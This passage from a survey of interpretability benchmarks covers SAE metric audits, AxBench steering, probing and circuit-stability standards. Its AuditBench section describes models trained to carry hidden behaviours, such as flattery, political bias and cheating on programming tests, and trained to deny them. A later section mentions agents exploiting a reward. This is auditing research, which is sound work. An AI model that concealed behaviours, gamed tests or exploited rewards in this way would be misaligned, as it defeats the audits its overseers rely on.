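| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either truth score, since the two measure different things and peak at different L0s. Sparse probing passes, but it saturates early. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

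TPP fails at 10 latents. At 500 latents it tracks MCC, but the score at that setting falls during training on a real model. TPP also correlated better with MCC on tasks about rare features that the SAEs were too small to include, which suggests that it responds to something other than clean latents. Its negative correlation with F1 may partly reflect L0, because F1 fell as L0 rose for most designs, while SAEBench had found that TPP tends to be higher when L0 is high.

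At 10 latents, SCR does about as well as sparse probing by these correlations. The main evidence against it at this setting comes from a dictionary that Chanin built by hand, with the exact direction and strength of the 4,096 most common features. This dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. It lacks the other 12,288 features, but every SCR task used only features it contains, so it should have scored highest.

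Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 depending on the artificial model's settings. Each of these figures comes from only five trained SAEs, too few for a reliable rank correlation. The case against SCR is therefore strongest for large numbers of latents. It is more mixed at 10 latents, where the correlation is good but the falls during training and the result for the perfect dictionary count against SCR.

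The artificial data limits what these tests can show. Every feature is a linear direction by construction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are related. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call SynthSAEBench a lower bound. A design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on real models, but success is much weaker evidence that a design will work on them. The data also arranges features in family trees, which may favour Matryoshka SAEs because their nested dictionaries suit a hierarchy.

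### The most reliable metric and its blind spot

Sae-probes performed best. Its scores varied by only 0.1% to 0.4% between runs on four public SAEs, improved throughout training, and separated the four very different SAEs more clearly than any other metric except those for reconstruction and prediction loss. Chanin credits two differences from ordinary sparse probing, but did not test them separately. Sae-probes covers 113 data sets instead of 5, so an odd result on one of them hardly affects the average. It also uses cross-validation to choose the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the classifier simple), testing several strengths on held-out parts of the training data, so the score depends less on an arbitrary setting.

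The audit did not check all of its recommended metrics directly against known features. Sae-probes consists of labelled texts, so Chanin could run only an artificial counterpart of sparse probing on the known features, not the 113 tasks. Automated interpretation also needs text, and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither could be checked this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the audit still recommends both, and that Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had come close to ordinary ones on the same kinds of test. A metric can be very repeatable without measuring whether an SAE has found the model's features.

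One of Chanin's own controls illustrates this. It takes a public SAE and shuffles its dictionary, so that every latent fires exactly as before but has the direction of another latent. Another control has a random encoder and the same L0 as the original. These scores come from a reduced version of the tests:

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretation | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
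| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled dictionary | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random encoder | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

The shuffled SAE is useless for editing a model, since changing any latent would add or remove the wrong thing. Both probing tests and automated interpretation still score it as highly as the original, because they depend only on when latents fire. SCR and RAVEL clearly detect the fault. Dropping SCR and TPP therefore leaves RAVEL as the only audited test, apart from reconstruction, that depends on the latents' directions, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers only facts about cities and Nobel laureates. An SAE with a random encoder has learned nothing about when to fire, but it scores almost 0.75 on sae-probes, so a score of 0.75 on that test is only slightly better than this baseline.

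### After the audit

The audit weakens the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs but does not overturn it. Two of their five wins on SAEBench are on SCR and TPP. RAVEL's Disentangle score passed the tests Chanin could run, and the audit did not cover absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also lead on known features in SynthSAEBench, which is separate evidence.

SAEBench's other authors do not appear to have replied publicly. The suite had already changed before the audit. According to its documentation, *SAE Bench*, version 0.6.0 includes sae-probes as an additional test and still lists SCR and TPP. The documentation also advises researchers to compare SAEs at several levels of sparsity, because many scores depend strongly on L0.

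Later papers have followed the audit's advice unevenly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on the 113 probing tasks and RAVEL, with the spread over five training runs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use SCR and TPP. In one series of SAEs in *Diminishing Returns*, SCR with 20 latents fell from 0.05 to −0.48 as the training budget grew tenfold, while the automated interpretation and loss recovered scores both improved.

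## AxBench and AuditBench: scoring methods by their usefulness

SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only with one another, so the best-scoring SAE may still do worse than a method that uses no SAE. A test of usefulness measures uplift, which is how much better a practical task goes with a tool than with the best simple method that doesn't use it. Sparsity then improves an SAE's score only if it helps with the task.

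### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on concept detection and steering. In concept detection, a method has to tell whether a text contains a given concept. In steering, it has to make a model work the concept into its answers. The tests used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a public list of machine-written descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it.

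For each concept they collected 144 training texts, half of which contained it. The test texts included hard cases, where a related word appeared with a different meaning. For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (*c*), its relevance to the instruction (*i*) and its fluency (*f*), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

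$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly. The table shows averages over models and layers.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to rate the text, or adds an instruction to use the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
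| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent whose description matches | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with selection | Uses the latent that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
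| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Counts words in the text | 0.914 | – |

The SAE does badly at both detection and steering, but for different reasons. Choosing the latent with labelled texts raises its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the detection failure comes from inaccurate descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions are partly to blame. However, choosing the latent this way did not improve steering. The linear probe also detects concepts very well but steers worse than the SAE, which suggests that a direction that indicates a concept often doesn't make the model express it.

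The bag-of-words method doesn't use the model's activations, yet it scores within 0.03 of the best method on the detection test, because machine-written texts about a concept tend to share vocabulary. A high detection score on such texts is therefore poor evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

### Choosing better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, traced part of the steering gap to the choice of latent. They amplified each latent while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checked whether the words its direction should promote became more likely. Latents that did well on this output test rarely also responded to those words in the input. That explains why the best detector in AxBench was no better at steering. They then discarded the latents with low output scores and repeated the steering test on Gemma 2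 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares the last row with the scores first reported. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain was present before they applied the filter. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this early gain. The filter also removes concepts whose latents fail the test, whereas the scores for the other methods cover all concepts.

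Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting. Sparser SAEs were not clearly better. The comparison favours SAEs because it tests only concepts for which a good latent exists. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the AxBench judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that were plainly about the right topic, so some of the low scores may be the judge's mistakes.

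The gap is therefore smaller than it first seemed, but no SAE method in these studies beat prompting. How to choose latents also remains unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking those with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Prompting is still the right comparison for someone who only wants text about baseball, though Jørgensen and Hansen consider it somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

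### Probing with and without SAEs

Detection matters most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. An SAE might be expected to help in those cases, because a classifier should need only a few of its latents if they correspond to concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no data sets, which the sae-probes metric later used to compare SAEs. The paper's main results are for Gemma 2 9B.

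Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing from a set of methods. The basic set has five kinds of classifier that read activations directly, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each data set, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and only then measures it on test data. The researchers then repeated this with SAE classifiers added to the set. Choosing the method before testing prevents a lucky test result from making SAEs look useful.

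With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and separately made one class rare. Adding SAEs did not meaningfully improve performance in either case. SAEs did no better than logistic regression in direct comparisons when up to half the labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but scored 0.64 on French translations.

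A further experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues shows that SAEs can appear to have a clear advantage when the baselines read fewer tokens. When both read only the last token, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. Their share of wins rose to 19.6% when they could use the strongest activation of each latent anywhere in the text, while the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could combine tokens too.

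SAEs did lead to some discoveries about the data. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known data set labels as grammatical, and many of those labels were wrong. Logistic regression also found such errors. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but no more accurate over the whole data set, so it must have done worse on the other sentences.

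Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy too, and point out that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a slight advantage. Still, their results agree with those from the causal-variable track, where SAE latents were no better than neurons at locating variables.

### AuditBench: finding hidden behaviours

AxBench and the probing tests specify the concept in advance, but an auditor who suspects that a model has an undesirable habit may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

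Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit to it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the transcript models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones. They trained the document models on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To discourage confessions, they trained some models only on answers that don't reveal the behaviour. For the others they used KTO, which also penalises answers in which the model confesses, and these models confessed less.

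The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most conditions it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
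|---|---|---|
| Text completion, automated | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| The same three, operated by the agent | – | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automated test of risky situations | 30.9% |
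| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honest answers to the activations | 22.3% |

The best three are black-box tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. Their automated versions use a second language model to write many varied prompts and return all the answers at once. The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, are two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions) and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The next table shows how much, on average, the white-box tools changed the success rate compared with ordinary chat.

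| Training against confession | Document models | Transcript models |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers only | +6.7 points | +0.9 points |
| KTO | −3.5 points | −3.8 points |

White-box tools helped only with the easiest group of models, where the average success rate over all tools was 51.3%. In the hardest group, the transcript models with KTO, the average was 22.2%, and no tool, white-box or not, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Automated text completion succeeded in 87% and 83% of audits on the two groups of document models, probably because it suits models that learned from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models without KTO, which may have improved the tools' results on models of that type.

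Some tools work better on particular models than their averages suggest. One document model is sceptical of AI regulation but shows this only when the conversation turns to particular laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE's active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the automated black-box tools reached 15.

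### The tool or the agent?

An audit can fail even when the tool works. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In one case, the model's hidden habit was to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. An SAE revealed latents for the format of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles. Tools can also distract the agent. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

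The quality of the implementation matters just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaces the honesty-steering tool with one that uses different training data and adds the direction more carefully. On the document models, the success rate was 83% to 91% with the new tool, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% without steering. The new white-box tool therefore matches the best black-box tool on these models, although the paper gives no results for the harder transcript models. The original ranking therefore applies to particular tools used by a particular agent, and it is little evidence of what could be learned from activations.

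### Are planted behaviours realistic?

The models may also be unrepresentative. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make interpretability look better than it is. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this on 61 small models. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

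The training method still strongly affected how well activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens revealed a quirk. The most realistic method, which works the quirk into the data of the model's original training, often made the quirk harder to detect. Training a different model to imitate one that already had the quirk generally made detection much harder still. SAEs gave too little signal for the main comparison. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones, but a tool's score on one kind of planted behaviour doesn't carry over to another.

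Some planted behaviours may barely be present in the models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen3 did, even at the low end of the estimate. Only 7 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama models showed their planted behaviours more than the original model did, which is a weaker requirement.

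### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used no planted behaviours. They ran models on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour and investigate its causes by editing the prompt.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
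  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma treated `max` as the upper limit and gave the wrong range. The misleading parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the investigator renamed them `a` and `b`.

Each experiment yields a claim that a specific edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigator chose to test them. After removing vague, unrepeatable and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

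A second agent then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. It may also consult one tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE with described latents, and a natural language autoencoder. The last of these, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences. The scores are AUROCs:

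| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any of the predictors. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, with more tool calls and with prompts that another AI had optimised overnight. Several of them had helped to develop the activation oracle or the natural language autoencoder, so they had an interest in a better outcome. The effect of a tool again depended heavily on which predictor used it. Access to the natural language autoencoder lowered Gemini's score by 0.139 but the other two predictors' scores by less than 0.01.

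The tools improved some of the predictors' answers and made others worse. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. They contained weaker clues for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the prediction based on the conversation alone raised its AUROC by 0.001. This may explain the contrast with planted behaviours. A planted quirk can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which is easy to notice. The cause of ordinary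 behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part matters.

The negative result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because these come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. It is also unclear how high a score is possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of such claims about their own behaviour, and the models only roughly matched Opus reading the conversation, so there may be little room for improvement. The task itself has no practical value, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. It stands in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested.

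### Useful explanations and true ones

Uplift is harder to fake than sparsity because a tool has to change the result of a task that someone else defined. But it doesn't measure whether a method's explanation of the network is true. Prompting does best at steering without explaining anything about the network. Text completion can expose a planted behaviour by getting the model to reproduce its training documents, regardless of the mechanism behind the behaviour. Chanin's audit showed that even the probing tests can't detect a shuffled dictionary.

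A correct explanation can also provide no uplift if the user could have guessed it. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described only the behaviours to two older Claude models, which were trained before these cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

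## What the benchmarks share and what a common standard would require

The benchmarks differ most in where the right answer comes from.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Source of the right answer | Main controls | What a high score does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | Ranking of edges | A circuit trained into the network | Swaps outside the circuit | That the method can handle redundancy and superposition |
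| MIB, circuit track | Behaviour that a circuit preserves | The full model's outputs | Random rankings, private tests | That the model needs this circuit |
| MIB, causal-variable track | Effect of swapping a variable | An algorithm the researcher proposes | Swapping the whole vector | That the model follows the algorithm |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact and keeping others | Known facts | Swapping the whole vector | That the model normally uses the feature |
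| Sparsity and reconstruction | Number of active latents and error | None beyond the original activation | Usually none | That the latents are the model's features |
| SAEBench | Eight properties of an SAE | Labelled texts, known facts and model outputs | Mostly other SAEs | That an SAE beats simpler methods |
| AxBench | Detecting and steering concepts | Texts written for each concept, and a judge's ratings | Prompting and simple classifiers | That the method explains the model |
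| AuditBench | Finding a hidden behaviour | A behaviour planted by training | Ordinary chat | That the tool finds behaviours nobody planted |

Most of these scores describe what one run of a method found and don't show whether a second researcher would have found the same thing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that each was partly right, but that their experimental methods had made the two impossible to compare.

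### How to tell whether two circuits match

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that a method of comparison can easily create agreement. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For example, given proofs of *p* and *q* and an irrelevant fact *d*, the network must output the command that proves "*p* and *q*". The names and irrelevant facts vary at random, but the rules of proof stay the same.

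The main comparison is between two trained networks with the same architecture, one of which has three-quarters of its weights fixed at zero. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from both, listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each, and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. They did the same for groups of connections. These are the results for proofs that both networks got right:

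| What they compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Top ten heads, with ties settled by the heads' numbering | 0.666 |
| Top ten heads, with ties settled at random | 0.028 |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 |
| The same, for a random baseline | 0.155 |

Many heads had equal scores, and the first rule filled the remaining places in numerical order, which favours the same low-numbered heads in both networks. The first two rows use identical circuits and scores, yet the networks appear to share most of their important heads in one row and almost none in the other. A separate analysis, using a scoring method that produced no ties at the cutoff, also found no more overlap between heads than chance.

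High overlap can mislead even without ties. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same network twice, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

They also varied the object they extracted. One was a compact circuit that preserves the prediction, another added the components that route information to and from it, and the third was a graph pruned until its loss reached a set limit. The evidence that this choice affects overlap is weaker, because the main figures average over the kinds of object. The loss limit did matter for another conclusion: three training conditions ranked differently by circuit size when the limit rose from 0.04 to 0.08. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies state:

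- which graph they report;
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold;
- the scoring and tie-breaking rules;
- the random baseline;
- whether an attention head is one node or has separate nodes for its query and key, the two parts that determine where it attends;
- the level at which they compare circuits, such as heads or connections;
- any negative controls and other checks that limit the interpretation.

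### Resampled data and changed settings

The circuit a researcher finds also depends on which examples they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the Mary-and-John, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. For the bootstrap test, they made 100 new data sets by sampling the original with replacement, and reran circuit discovery on each. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is again the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree.

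| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples (bootstrap) | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The rows are hard to compare because the rewording test left out subject-verb agreement. Resampling also changed the circuits more than new data did, which is surprising because averages over fresh samples should vary about as much as averages over resamples of the same size.

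To find the source of the variation, Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. Strong edges should still stand out, because averaging over 100 inputs makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. But many edges near the cutoff have similar effects, so small changes in the average determine which of them enter the circuit.

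Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in the chat version of Llama, one setting gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. Both agreed with the model on about 80% of inputs, but they shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The Mary-and-John circuits in the same experiment are less informative because they were poor to begin with. They had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

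Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed minimum has a drawback. If two random circuits each contain a share *k* of the edges, their expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{k^2}{2k-k^2} = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the edges but 0.82 for circuits with 90%, so large random circuits would pass a test based on overlap alone. Researchers should therefore report the chance overlap alongside the measured one.

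### Explanations filed as evidence

Unstable results matter more when somebody outside the research team has to rely on them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation describing the system's general logic. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The Act doesn't require circuits, and Lan and colleagues point out that such rules don't specify a method. Mahale considered a provider that files a circuit anyway, and tested whether a second competent analyst with the same model and software would file the same statement.

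Mahale fixed the plan in advance and varied seven choices: the discovery method, the ablation, the counterfactual, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from published software. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, this gave 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and main location in the network.

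The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers and spread it over many components. The next, from 28%, placed it in a few components in the late layers. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of analyses that give statement *c*, the chance that two analyses disagree is about

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

and here it is 73%. Mahale would accept a statement as evidence only if at least 80% to 95% of the defensible analyses gave it, depending on the regulator's tolerance. None came close.

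Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. Standardising the metric alone left it at 59%. The grid also includes circuits that a careful analyst would not report, such as those with ten edges, which chose the right name only about half the time. But weak circuits don't explain all the disagreement, because the statements differed in more than half of same-size comparisons for circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges. The study covers one model and one task.

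For a regulator or auditor, the result means that a circuit from one analysis is weak evidence, even if its faithfulness score is high. Mahale proposes that the provider list the defensible settings, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report how many analyses agree. A provider could raise the agreement by listing fewer settings, so it would be better for a standards body to write the list. The analyses may also agree on a false statement because they share the same error.

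### A protocol for circuit claims

A common standard could ask for seven things:

1. Every method uses the same inputs, paired counterfactuals and main ablation. Researchers state the size of the circuit, the rule for ties and exactly what the circuit keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all the outgoing edges of each source component, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
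2. Researchers also report the scores under other ablations, such as means and zeros, because faithfulness can rank the worse of two circuits higher, as Geng and colleagues found.
3. They test necessity as well as sufficiency, for instance with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' net score.
4. They compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, with a circuit for another task, and with one from a simple method such as patching one head at a time.
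5. They repeat the discovery on at least 100 resampled data sets, and with several seeds if the method involves training. They give intervals for every score and the chance level for every overlap.
6. The organisers score final entries on private inputs, with names and sentence templates that don't appear in the public data.
7. Every method also has to find the circuit in at least one network where the answer is known, with the same settings.

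Claims about features need different versions of some items. Suitable baselines would be whole-vector swaps and SAEs with random parts, and the known answer would come from artificial data. Researchers would also need to repeat the scoring, since Chanin's audit found that noise can determine which of two similar SAEs scores higher. Claims that a tool is useful need a test of uplift.

The fifth requirement is practical for EAP but not for exact patching on a large model, where a standard might allow fewer repeats and wider intervals. More than one circuit might meet all seven requirements, since many explanations pass the same test in a tiny XOR network.

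### What CircuitKIT already supplies

Software exists for about half of this list. CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, runs 13 discovery methods on the same data and applies the same checks to their results. It can turn a user's table of examples into paired inputs, and it discards pairs whose two halves have different numbers of tokens. Its six checks are:

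- behaviour recovered when everything outside the circuit takes counterfactual values;
- behaviour recovered when everything outside is replaced with zeros or means;
- overlap between circuits from different samples of the data;
- change in the score when the inputs are reworded or otherwise altered;
- comparison with circuits of the same size chosen at random or by the size of their weights;
- performance on a related task.

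Setting everything outside a circuit to counterfactual values can give a very different result from setting it to zero. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, one circuit recovered all of the behaviour with counterfactual values but only 24% with zeros. A circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model recovered 85% with counterfactual values. With zeros, its refusal score on harmful requests fell below the full model's score on harmless ones.

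Both checks keep the circuit and change the rest, so none of the six shows whether the circuit is necessary. The stability check has used only three samples, and its scores need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. For example, the Mary-and-John circuits in Llama 3.2 1B overlapped by 0.83 on average, but each keeps 371 of 528 components, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

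The toolkit also lacks private tests and a network with a known circuit. Seth and colleagues compared circuits in GPT-2 Small with 15 of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. One method recovered 89% of the behaviour by the first check and 100% by the second, yet none of its top 15 components was among those heads. Twelve were MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues' account doesn't cover. The comparison therefore can't show which account is right, but a test on a network built with a known circuit could.

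### The case against one standard

People want circuits for different purposes, and the best metric for one may be the wrong metric for another. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to decide which 30% of Llama 3.2 3B to remove while preserving its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Methods with higher faithfulness under counterfactual patching tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). When they instead stored most of the weights at lower precision, faithfulness under patching did not significantly predict the outcome, while faithfulness under ablation did (0.73). The first result comes from one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues don't present it as a general law, but it shows that an engineer who wants to shrink a model shouldn't choose a method by its faithfulness score alone.

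Even "simple" has at least three meanings, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish in *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper that applies criteria from the philosophy of science to interpretability. It can refer to the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. SAEs can rank differently on the first two. Suppose one SAE uses 4 latents out of a million for each token, and another uses 6 out of a thousand. The first is sparser, but specifying which of its latents are active takes about 75 bits, compared with 50 for the second. The first SAE would therefore score better under a standard that rewarded low L0, but might score worse under one that rewarded short descriptions.

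Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which combine accuracy and simplicity. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, and a better explanation allows a higher bound or a shorter proof. However, nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models this way. Barez and colleagues also divide evaluation into several dimensions, five in their case.

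Developers may also tune their methods to a fixed target. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to find circuits and warns that a circuit can score high on faithfulness only because the agent has learned to exploit the reward. The paper therefore checks whether the circuit contains the published components, whether the behaviour collapses without it, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. Developers could tune their methods to pass these checks too. Private inputs prevent a method from memorising answers, but not from optimising a published formula. Organisers could make this harder by also keeping one ablation and one built network secret, and replacing them from time to time.

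These objections apply more to a single score than to common controls and reporting rules. A researcher who cares only about compression still needs a random baseline and repeated runs. Lan and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that standards would be premature or restrictive, proposing minimal guidelines that the field can keep revising. They also stress that passing a checklist doesn't prove a study is right.

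A checklist's reliability also depends on the evidence used to mark each item. Lan and colleagues had a language model check a written explanation of a Mary-and-John circuit against ten criteria. The explanation passed eight, failing only on repeated seeds and on ties, but the check covered only the text, not the experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes evaluators that also run a study's code. In one example, the results were written up as strongly supporting the proposed circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the baseline.
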